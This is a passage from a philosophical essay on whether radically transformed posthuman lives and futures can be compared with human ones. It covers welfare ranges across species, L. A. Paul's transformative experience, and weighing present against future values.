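But a posthuman life that scores 9 for both is worth 9 whatever the weights are, while the human life can't be worth more than 8. A posthuman life that scores 3 and 2 is worth at most 3, while the human life is worth at least 4. These rankings hold even if friendship has different weights in human and posthuman lives, as it may well have for herd animals and solitary ones. So Holm's answer rules out a ranking only when each life scores higher than the other on something, though this will often be so for very different lives. He could also doubt that a single scale for friendship fits both kinds of being, or that friendship and understanding are all that matters in a posthuman life.

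### 135 copies of Earth

Even if we could rank every individual life, we might be unable to rank the worlds that contain them. Holm illustrates this aggregation problem with 135 copies of Earth. They might be worth 135 times as much as one Earth, 11.6 times as much if value grows with the square root of the number of copies, or no more than one Earth if a copy adds nothing new.

Now suppose the lives on the copies are worse than ours. The table gives the total value of the 135 copies, with a single Earth like ours worth 1.

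| Quality of each copy, compared with our Earth | Value grows in proportion to number | Value grows with the square root | Extra copies add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just as good | 135 | 11.6 | 1 |
| A tenth as good | 13.5 | 1.16 | 0.1 |
| A twentieth as good | 6.75 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, the copies are a great improvement on our Earth according to one rule and a great loss according to the others. We know everything about the copies, so people who disagree about this example disagree about what makes one outcome better than another, and they would still disagree if they visited all 135 planets. This matters for radically transformed futures because many of them would contain vastly more people than the present does.

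### A chain of small steps

Bostrom's story of gradual improvement, which runs from a knee that stops hurting to music far beyond Mozart, suggests a way to compare lives that are too different to compare directly. A series of a hundred lives could run from an ordinary one to a posthuman one, with each only slightly different from the one before. If each life is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. This assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Nearly everyone accepts this, although the philosopher Larry Temkin has challenged it.

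The argument is valid, so any doubt has to be about the steps. Each step must be an improvement overall, because a series of steps that are each merely no worse than the last can still end badly. Suppose H− is a human life slightly worse than H. The small-improvement test suggests that a posthuman life, P, could be on a par with both. Someone who moves from H to P and then from P to H− never moves to a worse life than the one they just had, yet ends up with a worse life than they started with. A gradual transition could go wrong in the same way if people accepted each change because it was no worse than what they had.

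Nor is it enough that each life is comparable with the next. Chang mentions a rule that many economists accepted from the 1930s on, because they thought that one person's well-being could not be measured against another's. Under this rule, one state of affairs is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. If some people gain and others lose, the states are incomparable. Take three states, with your well-being written first and mine second:

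(10, 9)  (10, 10)  (9, 10)

Two states can each be comparable with a third without being comparable with each other. Suppose you do better in one state and I do better in another, so the two are incomparable. A third state can still be better than both, and so comparable with each.

Chang's own chaining argument avoids this mistake. She claims that if two very different things are comparable, changing one of them slightly in a single respect can't make them incomparable. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, her name for a very bad sculptor, so a slightly better Talentlessi must still be comparable with Mozart. Enough of these small improvements lead to Michelangelo, who must therefore be comparable with Mozart too. By the same reasoning, a happy human life is clearly better than a wretched posthuman one, so it should also be comparable with each slightly less wretched posthuman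 life, all the way up to P.

However, Chang admits that her principle fails for the economists' rule, where raising your well-being from 9 to 10 in the last state is enough to make it comparable with the first. She therefore restricts the principle to cases where we can balance one respect against another. Holm doubts that we can do this with posthuman lives, so the argument won't persuade him. Chang also notices that many small changes of one kind can introduce a value of a different kind. A lawyer whose salary rises by small steps from $82,000 to $515,600 eventually joins the upper class, which is a different kind of value from having more money. Similarly, minds that share slightly more of their thoughts each year might at some point stop being separate people.

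Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument goes wrong because "comparable" is a vague word like "heap". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a single grain is a heap, and Elson argues that the chaining argument makes the same mistake. Chang had anticipated this objection and replied that things are either comparable or not, with no degrees in between, but Elson thinks this reply fails.

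The chain of improvements is therefore the more promising argument, but it works only as far as someone can check the steps. In Bostrom's story, that is not much beyond the 170th birthday.

### Judges who have known both lives

Perhaps someone who had lived both kinds of life could compare them. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that of two pleasures, the more desirable is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both would decidedly prefer. He thought it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagreed, it was because he knew only his own side of the question.

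Mill's judges had never been pigs or, presumably, fools. They had enjoyed food and drink as intelligent humans do, which may not be how a pig enjoys them. A person who became posthuman after fifty years as a human would be a much better judge, because she would have lived both lives. But she would have to rely on memory. The philosopher Jeff McMahan told Chang that when he compares whiskeys, his memory of the first has faded by the time he gets to the second, and that further rounds don't help. Chang avoids the problem by changing the example to two dresses hanging side by side, but nobody can view two lives side by side.

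Posthuman memory might be perfect, of course. Even so, to remember being delighted by a song is not to be delighted by it now, and a woman who has outgrown the song may find it hard to say how good it was. Ideally, we would also hear from people who had changed in the other direction, from posthuman to human. They might have trouble as witnesses, though, because a human brain might be unable to hold a posthuman memory. Anyone who fully remembered both lives might have to be posthuman, which would leave us with judges from only one side. (Whether their testimony could guide someone who had not yet changed is a further problem, which L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises.)

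If no such judge exists, we can try to imagine being one. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, finds this method unreliable for comparing animals. She asks how anyone could tell by introspection whether a lungfish swimming in a tank is better off than a lion resting on the grass. The answer would mostly reflect the observer's own preferences, and if two observers disagreed, there would be no further facts to settle the disagreement.

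Real judges might also disagree. If those who had lived both lives were evenly split between preferring the human one and the posthuman one, Mill's test would give no winner. We might expect the same split if the two lives were on a par.

### Measuring welfare across species

Animal welfare scientists already have to compare very different minds without such judges. Browning explains the difficulty with two otters she used to work with, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose both get some crayfish, and a combined measure of their calls and heart rates gives 200 for Paddy and 100 for Sneezy. Paddy might be enjoying the food twice as much, or Sneezy might be enjoying it just as much but showing it less.

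To choose between these explanations, we have to assume that the otters are alike in some way. If the same score reflects the same feeling in both, Paddy is enjoying the food twice as much. Suppose instead that they have the same capacity for pleasure and suffering, and that across all conditions Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. Then Paddy is (200 − 15) / (350 − 15), or 55%, of the way from her worst state to her best. Sneezy is (100 − 2) / (180 − 2), or also 55%, of the way, so the two otters are enjoying the food equally. The data fit both assumptions. Browning thinks that similar brains, a shared evolutionary history or agreement among several kinds of measurement can justify choosing one assumption over the other.

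In 2021, the research organization Rethink Priorities began its Moral Weight Project, an attempt to compare species. The project's *Welfare Range Estimates* covers 11 farmed species. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can be in at a given time. The researchers assumed that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that these evolved to help animals recognize what is good or bad for them, make decisions and learn. They then searched the scientific literature for evidence of more than 100 traits that might indicate how intense such experiences can be, combined the results in several models, and adjusted for how fast each species might experience time and how likely it is to be conscious.

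The results for some of the species are below. A human's range is 1.

| Species | Middle estimate | Low estimate (5th percentile) | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 | 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 | 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 | 1.149 |

The figures leave out how long each animal lives, so the middle estimate for chickens does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. If an animal has a range of 0.5 and lives for 10 years, a human who lives for 80 years has 16 times its total capacity for welfare. People can use the ranges to put benefits to animals and humans in the same units. Suppose that a chicken's range is 0.1, and that leaving a cage moves a hen from halfway between neutral and her worst possible state to a quarter of the way. If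 the good and bad halves of each range are the same size, a year out of the cage is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 healthy years of human life.

The estimates are so uncertain that a pig's worst pain might be anywhere from 200 times less intense than ours to slightly more intense. Rethink Priorities also found it implausible that bees ranked above salmon, but kept the result because its researchers knew of no principled way to correct it.

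Brobin (2026) argues in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that people put too much trust in the project's numbers. The main model counts a trait as either present or absent, so it treats shrimp and bonobos alike if both are "social". Some species may score low only because few people have studied them. If the researchers had used 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen, the more intelligent animals would probably have outscored the others by more. Bob Fischer, who led the project, acknowledged all these limitations. He called the models toys and said he had never taken the precise figures very seriously, but added that we should have low confidence in the alternatives too.

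According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tatjana Višak argues in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* that every species has the same capacity for welfare, so a happy mouse can be as well off as a happy human. If she is right, the happiest posthuman would not necessarily be better off than the happiest human.

Extending such a method to posthumans would be even harder, because its list includes only traits that scientists have looked for in animals and so omits any ability that no animal has ever had. Estimates based on brain size also vary too widely to settle the matter. In a comment on Brobin's post, Vasco Grilo considered welfare ranges proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power. He found that a power of 0.188 fits the project's later estimates well, but treated anything from 0 to 2 as reasonable. If a posthuman had a thousand times as many neurons as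 we do, its welfare range would be the same as ours with a power of 0, about 3.7 times ours with 0.188, and a million times ours with 2.

Much would depend on how the posthuman came about. An uploaded mind that kept the structure of a human brain would share a good deal of our anatomy, at least in software, and would have inherited the results of our evolution. A mind that engineers designed from scratch might share neither. Unlike a chicken, it could talk to us, but if it rated its happiness at nine out of ten, we would face the puzzle of Paddy and Sneezy again.

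### Rankings that survive great differences

We can sometimes rank lives without knowing how to convert one scale into another. If a human life contains more good than bad, its welfare is above zero. If a posthuman life contains more bad than good, its welfare is below zero. The posthuman life is then worse, because a negative number stays negative at any conversion rate. The same reasoning can favor posthumans. A child who dies after years of severe pain may have had a life below zero. If so, any posthuman life above zero would be better, even if the best posthuman lives are only on a par with the best human ones.

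So if the transition led to a world of constant agony, we could rank the lives in it below an ordinary happy one, however strange its inhabitants were. But we would need good evidence that they were in agony. Browning is confident that an otter's signs of pleasure don't secretly express pain, because an animal that approached what it hated would be unlikely to survive. This evolutionary argument doesn't apply to a mind that someone designed. These beings might also enjoy some good we can't conceive of, which makes the agony worthwhile. Nobody can rule this out, but severe pain tends to leave people unable to enjoy even the goods they have, so an optimist would need a reason to think that this good was different.

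The aggregation problem doesn't affect the ranking here. If one such world has a value of −1, then 135 copies are worth −135, −11.6 or −1, depending on how their values are aggregated. All three are lower than the value of a single Earth whose people are mostly glad to be alive.

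## Value that only experience could reveal

Someone who had been both human and posthuman might be able to say which life was better. The rest of us would still have to decide whether her judgment was any guide to how we would find posthuman life. The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks people already face a similar problem in some of their most important choices.

### The vampire and the parent

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. You would gain strength, speed and new senses, but you would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, which modern vampires get from cows and chickens. All your friends have done it. They say that they would never go back, and that they can't explain why to a mere human. Paul thinks relying solely on what they say would be suspect, because they now have the preferences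 of vampires.

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned without it. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul gives the example of tasting durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call ambrosia and others compare to "eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer". An experience is personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. A transformative experience does both, and Paul's best-known real example is having a first child. New parents usually feel an intense attachment unlike any they have felt before and come to care about different things.

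Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally, you should take the option with the highest expected value, so you need a value for each possible outcome.
2. In big personal choices, part of an outcome's value is what it would be like for you to live it. Paul calls this its subjective value.
3. To find an outcome's subjective value, you have to imagine living it.
4. You can't imagine an experience of a kind you have never had.
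5. So if an option would give you such an experience, you can't rationally choose or reject it on the basis of what it would be like.

The conclusion doesn't rule out choosing on some other basis. *Choosing to be changed*, an essay on Paul's argument, mentions a queen who decides to have a child because the country needs an heir. She can do that rationally without wondering what motherhood will be like.

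Paul holds that parenthood is unimaginable beforehand, though neither inconceivable nor opaque. A childless person can read a thousand accurate pages about it and still not know what it is like to be a parent. If this is right, forecasting can't solve the problem, because even a complete description of posthuman life wouldn't tell us what it is like to live it.

### Choosing in order to find out

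Paul's solution is to base the choice on whether you want to discover what being a vampire is like, however good or bad it turns out to be. You can know whether you want to find out, even though you can't know whether you would enjoy it. It is rational to accept the bite if you want to make that discovery and to refuse it if you would rather not.

Few philosophers have accepted this solution. Villiger (2024) reports three objections in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate. One concerns Paul's reason for setting aside values we can know in advance, such as moral ones. She thinks an unknown experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh them, but then it might outweigh the value of discovery too. If discovery is worth 5 to you, and the life you discover could be worth anything from −100 to 100, the value of discovery does little to settle the choice.

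Another objection is that it isn't clear what kind of value discovery has. If its value lies in what discovering feels like, you can't know that value until you have made the discovery. If it lies in something else, such as having a wider range of experiences, it is another of the values that Paul says can't settle the matter alone.

Finally, curiosity is no help in choosing between two transformative options. A woman who could either upload her mind or merge it with a group of others would discover something new either way.

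Some people also don't care much about discovery. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) admits to being one of them and doubts that this is irrational. According to *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* (2019), there is some truth in Paul's approach when someone is trying a new taste in a safe setting, but it is less convincing for a choice like parenthood. That seems right, since someone who tries durian for breakfast out of curiosity and hates it loses very little.

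### Treating it as ordinary uncertainty

Many critics deny that there is a special problem. Decision theory already allows for uncertainty, and your future tastes are just one more thing you might not know.

Pettigrew shows how this would work in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. Suppose someone who has never eaten Vegemite can bet on a coin toss, winning a slice of toast with Vegemite on heads and losing £1 on tails. He can't put a value on heads, so he divides it into finer possibilities, such as "heads, and I love Vegemite" and "heads, and I hate it". He can value each of these without imagining the taste, so he now needs only a credence in each.

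The credences can come from other people. In Pettigrew's example, a survey of a large random sample from your own population finds that 70% put a high value on being a parent and 30% put a low value on it. Without other evidence, you might reasonably be 70% confident that you would value it highly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the high value is 10, the low value is −10, and a childless life is worth 3 to you. Then having a child has an expected value of

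0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

which is slightly better than 3.

Paul replies that a choice made in this way isn't authentic, because it relies on statistics about strangers instead of your own point of view. She describes Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the data suggest otherwise. Paul finds this bizarre, but Bykvist doesn't see why, since if Sally wanted a child in order to be happy, she has learned something relevant to her choice.

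Pettigrew points out that you would stop trusting the 70% figure if you learned that the people in the survey had drastically different values from yours in every other area of life. So you were using other people as evidence about yourself, not just deferring to the majority, and I can't see anything inauthentic in that.

A more technical worry concerns how the values are measured. A common method, which Moorhouse and MacAskill used for whole futures, is to ask which gamble you would accept in place of a sure thing. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0. If a certain holiday in Italy appeals to you exactly as much as a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, the holiday is worth 7.5. This method assumes that a risk matters only for what it might lead to. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, points out that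 mountaineers value climbing partly because it is dangerous, and argues that some transformative experiences are similar. A teacher may be proud of having stayed idealistic when she could easily have become cynical. If the risk itself is part of what she values, the method will get the value of her choice wrong.

In *Transformative Choices* (2015), Chang agrees that Paul's cases raise no difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice. She also thinks that experiences we strictly can't know about beforehand are very rare. Most new experiences resemble old ones in some respects. According to Bykvist, Paul moves toward this view in her afterword, where she allows that only some features of an experience may matter to its value. Someone who has loved a vulnerable person and gone without sleep may already know enough about parenthood to judge it roughly.

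### Letting other values decide

You could also refuse to become a vampire because you think it is wrong, without considering what it would be like. Bykvist and Stefánsson reply to Paul along these lines in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017). According to Villiger, they hold that values that don't depend on what an experience is like can often settle a choice, except for a "texture fetishist", who thinks an outcome's value depends almost entirely on how it feels to live it.

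Villiger defends Paul by arguing that the unknown part of the value can always swamp the known part. But how likely this is matters more than whether it is possible. Most people who become doctors don't find the experience so wonderful or so awful that curing patients becomes irrelevant.

Swamping is a more serious possibility with posthuman life, because its pleasures and pains might be far more intense than ours. Some enthusiasts base their case on this intensity, promising joys beyond anything a human has felt. They can't also say that we may ignore what the experience is like, since on their view the experience supplies most of the value. Paul's argument is less of a problem for someone who wants the transition because it would end malaria.

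### Do people predict new experiences any worse?

Paul's argument depends on a claim about what people can imagine, which Mathony and Messerli (2022) tried to test in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*. Affective forecasting is predicting how you will feel. In a typical study, some participants predict how happy they will be after an event, such as a football game or an HIV diagnosis. Others report how happy they are afterwards, and the researchers compare the answers.

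Mathony and Messerli reviewed 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, sorting them by whether the experience studied was transformative. They classed an experience as transformative if it was new in kind and would change what the person cared about. They excluded many of the studies, mostly because they asked about particular emotions instead of general happiness or didn't fit clearly into either category.

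| | Transformative experiences | Other experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 4 | 44 |
| Participants | 926 | 4,104 |
| Average size of the error (Hedges's *g*) | 0.7057 | 0.6969 |

Hedges's *g* measures the gap between predicted and reported happiness in units of roughly one standard deviation. Both groups were wrong by about 0.7, a medium-sized error, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.486). Since a real difference can go undetected, Mathony and Messerli also tested whether the two averages were close enough to count as equivalent. They set the limit at 0.24, the smallest effect they had found anyone treating as clinically relevant, and the difference was well within it (*p* < 0.001). They conclude that Paul's main argument is mistaken, provided that predicting happiness is a fair measure of what she means.

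I would put less weight on the result than the researchers do, because there were only four studies of transformative experiences and a fifth could easily have moved the average. The result also looks more precise than it is, because the statistical test treated the participants as separate observations although the analysis used a single figure for each study.

The finding also isn't very reassuring. It may show that we are as bad at predicting how we'll feel after a football game as after a life-changing diagnosis. Mathony and Messerli admit they can't rule out that participants based their predictions on outside evidence, such as how other people had coped. A person facing an HIV test has such evidence, but nobody yet has it for posthuman life.

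### Enhancements that nobody can rationally choose

Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply Paul's argument to human enhancement. They have three premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the person choosing takes account of enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough relevant information about a transformative experience before choosing it.
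3. Human enhancements can be transformative experiences, or lead to them.

They conclude that in some cases it may be impossible in principle to choose a radical enhancement rationally, in Paul's sense of best serving the chooser's own values. Such enhancements include a huge increase in intelligence or moral sensitivity, or joining a hive mind.

The paper illustrates the first premise with a game show in which you must choose between two boxes of money. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, while the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud noise. None of these facts helps you work out which box holds more money.

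They also discuss astronauts. Many people who have seen the Earth from space describe a profound change in how they think about it and about humanity. Buzz Aldrin also found the experience profound, but afterwards had "no sense of calling" and struggled with alcoholism for years. A new astronaut today can still learn something from these earlier accounts. Nobody has ever had an IQ of 500, so the first person to consider it would have no such accounts to learn from, like people before the first spaceflight.

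The game show example doesn't quite support their conclusion, because a lack of information may leave you free to choose either option instead of making one irrational, as with the comfortable room and the sealed door.

Lyreskog and McKeown suggest in a footnote that staying unenhanced is different, because you know what your present life is like and can rationally choose to continue it. This is close to Holm's defense of keeping what we have. But Lyreskog and McKeown's own account of rational choice seems to rule out that choice, because you can't tell which option has the higher expected value if you know the value of only one.

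They don't call for a ban on transformative enhancements, noting that we let people have children and fly to the Moon, but they suggest that anyone considering one should have support in deciding. They also accept that it could be rational to choose one to explore a new state of mind, or to join friends who had already changed, but they find that transhumanists rarely give such reasons.

### When there is nobody to ask

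Pettigrew's method still works in theory when nobody has had the experience before. In the survey example, let *p* be your credence that you would value the new life highly. Its expected value is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10, which is more than 3 whenever *p* is above 0.65. With the survey, *p* was 0.7, which was enough to decide the question. Without a survey, the formula is still correct, but you may have no grounds for putting *p* above or below 0.65. Bykvist accepts that there might be a genuine problem if someone can't form reasonable credences about how they would respond.

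We have much testimony about other big changes, such as gaining sight or becoming a parent, but it comes from people who changed only slightly and remained human. By Pettigrew's test, we should trust it less the more a posthuman's responses are likely to differ from theirs.

Once a few people had changed, they could tell us about it, although their reports might be hard to interpret. Villiger cites a finding that people with paraplegia, kidney failure or cancer consistently rate their well-being higher than healthy people do when asked to imagine having these conditions. Perhaps the healthy people imagine them badly, or perhaps the patients now judge their lives by different standards. We would face the same doubt if a posthuman reported being delighted.

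Testimony would be more useful if the change were gradual. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) counts growing from a ten-year-old into a thirty-year-old as a transformative experience. A ten-year-old can't grasp what it is like to be thirty, but could learn a lot about being eleven from an older friend. Similarly, people who were slowly becoming posthuman could ask those one step ahead of them what it was like. The answers would help them decide whether to take the next step, but wouldn't tell them whether they would like the eventual result.

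The most defensible reply is that other values can decide, since it doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. If a method of enhancement killed half the people who tried it, most of us could reject it without knowing how the survivors felt. Some experiences are also easy to judge without having had them. Villiger mentions having a leg amputated without anesthetic, which we know would be terrible, as an exception to Paul's rule. A world of constant agony is easy to reject for the same reason. We have no equally clear example of a good experience, because nobody has felt the joys that are supposed to make posthuman life so desirable.

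### When other people will live there

Paul's argument is about a person choosing her own future. But many of the people who will live in a radically transformed future are not the ones choosing it, and some don't exist yet.

This removes the main reason for insisting on imagination. A health minister who approves a vaccine doesn't have to imagine being each child who receives it, and nobody would call the decision inauthentic because it relied on statistics. What posthuman lives are like for posthumans still matters to how good their future is, but the person choosing needs only some kind of evidence of how well those lives will go. So step 3 of the argument fails for choices of this sort, and so does the conclusion. The ordinary difficulty of finding evidence remains, and it may be severe.

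Paul's solution is weaker than her argument. Someone who dies before the posthumans arrive won't discover what their lives are like, and even someone who lived to see them would need a better reason than curiosity to choose that future. *Choosing to be changed* argues that when a transformative choice directly affects other people, our reasons should often be ones they could accept. Its main example is Julia, an English doctor considering work in a Syrian hospital. She could tell her patients that she came because she values helping people in need, but she could hardly tell them that she came to find out what a war was like. Roden's proposal to create posthumans so that we can evaluate them has a similar weakness.

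People born after the transition wouldn't have a transformative experience, since posthuman life would be the only life they had known. The people who lived through it would, and many of them might not have chosen it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a distinction by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit that fits their situation. A person *opts* for a new life if she faces the choice and makes it her own. She is *converted* if others force new values on her, and she *drifts* if circumstances carry her along. If 60% of a population voted for the transition, those voters might have opted for it, but the other 40% would not have. If the transition happened slowly, almost everyone might drift into it.

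It is also unclear who could consent on behalf of those who voted no. Medical ethicists already disagree about whether a patient can give informed consent to therapy with psychedelic drugs, which may change her values in ways she can't foresee. If she can't consent for herself, a majority of her neighbors can hardly consent for her. Lyreskog and McKeown's comparison with flights to the Moon is weaker when the change affects a whole society, because people who don't want the change may have no other society to live in, whereas those who don't want to go to the Moon can stay at home.

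## By whose standards the future is judged

Suppose nobody grieves by the year 2400. When someone dies, their friends adjust their own brains and feel cheerful again by evening. They remember the dead fondly and treat one another well, and they think of our funerals roughly as we think of bloodletting. Many people alive today would be appalled by this world even after watching a long, accurate film about it, and the people who live there would pity us if they watched a film about our lives.

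Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides already have the facts. To say which world is better, we have to decide whose standards to apply. We could use our own, use those of the people living in that future, give some weight to each, or look for standards that are correct whoever is judging.

The choice of standards affects how much we need to know. We need facts about the future to judge it by our own standards, but to judge it by the standards of the people living then, we also need to know what they will approve of, which may be one of the hardest things to find out.

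### Our own values

One reason to judge the future by our own values is that we have no others to choose with. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) defends this view against the futurist Ted Chu, who thinks humanity's purpose is to create "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward across the universe. For Chu, human happiness matters only if it serves that goal. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt the goal if it serves nothing they already care about. No law or moral system demands it, few people want it, and the result would not include us.

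As Blackford points out, this would commit us to opposing any future whose people have different values only if we valued keeping our present values exactly as they are, and most of us don't. Children want to grow up even though they sense that adults care about different things. People train as doctors or join the army knowing that it will change what matters to them. Societies can be open to change in the same way. If our ancestors had foreseen that we would drop many of their sexual taboos, they might have prevented it, and most of us are glad they didn't.

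But people who choose such changes usually know something about them beforehand. A medical student can watch doctors at work and ask them how the job has changed them. Blackford borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard, who would say that the student *aspires* to a role she partly understands, while a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" is on an *adventure*. For now, radical enhancement can only be an adventure, since nobody has been through it. When a whole society changes, the risks are greater and harder to specify. Blackford therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements and assessing the results after each step. He adds that no step should weaken the empathy that holds societies together.

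Moving gradually would supply the missing role models, but it wouldn't settle whose standards to use. At each stage, people would judge the changes by the values they held by then. Suppose we could measure how much people value privacy on a scale from 0 to 100, and each generation accepts a fall of 5 points. After twenty generations, people might not value privacy at all, even though nobody had ever agreed to a large change. The first generation might have been horrified by the result. Blackford could reply that we reached our present values in much the same way and are glad to have them. That is true, but we aren't neutral judges of that process, because we judge it by the values it gave us.

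"Our own values" also differ a lot from person to person. Some people alive today, for example, would be delighted to stop grieving. Blackford thinks some clashes of value in modern societies are fundamental and permanent, so present values will give more than one answer to many questions.

### Values suited to a kind of being

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a more principled reason for using human standards, a view he calls species relativism. On this view, experiences and ways of living that members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another. If Agar is correct, we are right to value grief as part of love, even though the people of 2400 may be right to do without it if they are no longer human. But humans deciding whether to change should judge by human values. Agar accepts enhancements up to about the highest levels that humans now reach, but he rejects going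 far beyond them because he thinks we would end up with less of what humans value. People who no longer aged, for example, might become terrified of accidents or lose their attachment to those they now love.

Blackford doubts that humans share enough values for this argument. Nearly all societies have valued their own survival and security, love for kin, and some concern for outsiders, but beyond that people differ widely. The shared values might even favor radical enhancement, since many people resent ageing and want more time than they will get. Evolution may also have produced a species whose nature is to try to change itself. And a person could value what humans value without valuing being human.

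Another objection is that radically enhanced people might still be human. Agar uses the common biological definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. He thinks radical enhancement would probably create a barrier to breeding, so that the enhanced would no longer be human. Blackford replies that ageless people might mostly marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do, without cutting themselves off from everyone else. They would then still be human by Agar's definition, however strange their values had become. Blackford concludes that species relativism adds little to Agar's argument, because Agar's worry about fearful or detached people who never age is really that we would change for the worse by our current standards.

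Species relativism is also hard to apply to a slow transition. If people changed a little in each generation, there might be no generation in which human standards stopped being the right ones.

### Their values

We have good reason to judge the future by the standards of its people, because they will have to live in it. If a Victorian found our marriages shocking, that would not show that they were going badly. *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) raises a similar question about living wills. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian signs a document asking her carers never to give her meat. Years later, she has advanced dementia and asks for a sausage. Pettigrew wonders why her earlier self should decide for her later one. He thinks carers may need to help her understand the consequences of her choices, but should be very reluctant to impose values she no longer holds.

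People can come to approve of something merely because someone did it to them. Governments sometimes use nudges, which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others, and one test of a nudge is whether the people it affected approve of it afterwards. In a paper on this test, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's worry that a nudge might pass the test only because it changed people's values. The worry is more serious for posthumans, because an engineer who designed their minds could make them adore whatever world they live in. Every future would then pass the test, including those that nobody would choose now.

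Pettigrew also argues that "I'll be glad I did it" is a bad reason for a choice. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he describes Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait. Most people would say she should wait. She would be just as glad of the other child, and at present she strongly prefers to avoid the illness.

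She ignores her present values, and she also makes the wrong comparison between future ones. Pettigrew illustrates this with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and then you get the chocolate. You should choose based on how much you will like what you get, not whether you will prefer it to the alternative. So you should choose the first menu, even though you will then wish your dessert were chocolate. Similarly, we learn little from hearing that the people of 2400 prefer their world to ours. We would need to know how good they find it, and how good the people of some other future would find theirs.

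Approval that follows a change in circumstances is not always suspect. In the article on dementia, Pettigrew imagines a successful lawyer who once enjoyed fine food and art galleries and now enjoys coloring in pictures. Someone with few options may pay closer attention to them and notice pleasures that a busy lawyer missed, though people tend to assume that she has merely lowered her standards to fit what is left to her. He contrasts this with preferences that people form under oppression. So before giving weight to the approval of people who don't grieve, we might ask how they came to approve, including whether they had tried both ways of mourning or their employers had adjusted them to avoid days off work.

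### Giving weight to both

Someone who thinks that both sets of values count could combine them, and Pettigrew works out how one person might do this. He treats a person as something like a company, made up of past, present and future selves who take turns running it. The self in charge should rely on its own credences about what will happen. But it should value each outcome by a weighted average of how much each self would value it:

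U = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ

Here *u*₁ is the value the first self would give the outcome, α₁ is that self's weight, and so on. The weights add up to 1.

One of his examples is Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She likes to direct her own work, so police work doesn't appeal to her. However, research suggests that police training makes recruits value conformity more, and she would probably come to like the job very much. Pettigrew gives the outcomes these values:

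| | Past self | Present self | Future self in that job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If her future self has weight *w*, police work is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w* = 2 + 16*w*. Conservation is worth 6 whatever *w* is, so she should join the police if *w* is more than 1/4. If all three selves have equal weight, *w* is 1/3 and police work is worth about 7.3, which is more than conservation's 6.

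Pettigrew rejects equal weights because of what he calls the Stoic objection. Under equal weights, people can raise their total by acquiring whatever values their surroundings will satisfy. Someone in a misogynist society might get a higher total by learning to like it than by working to reform it. He therefore suggests giving a self less weight the further its values are from your present ones, at least on the matters at stake. If this reduced *w* to 0.1, police work would be worth 3.6 and Aneri should choose conservation.

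*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) says that changing values also raise problems for societies trying to shape humanity's far future. Its method, which takes a weighted average of different values, is harder to use there. Suppose the transition would turn eight billion people into a trillion posthumans. If everyone had equal weight, the posthumans would have more than 99% of the total, so the average would barely differ from their view. If weights shrank as values diverged, beings very unlike us might have almost no weight, and the average would stay close to our view. The verdict would therefore depend mainly on how we set the weights. We would also have to measure their approval and ours on one scale, the same problem Browning had with her two otters.

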